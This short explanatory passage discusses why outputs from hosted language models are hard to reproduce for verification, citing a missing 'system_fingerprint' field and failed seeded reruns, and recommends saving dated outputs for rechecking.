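A verifier may be unable to find out some settings of a hosted model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI provides a "system_fingerprint" field to help users track changes to its systems. But *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a test of a hosted model in which no response included this field. Resending identical requests with the same seed reproduced none of four outputs, compared with all 34 on a system the researchers controlled. For a hosted model, the verifier should therefore save every word and answer with its date, so that others can at least recheck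 the counts.
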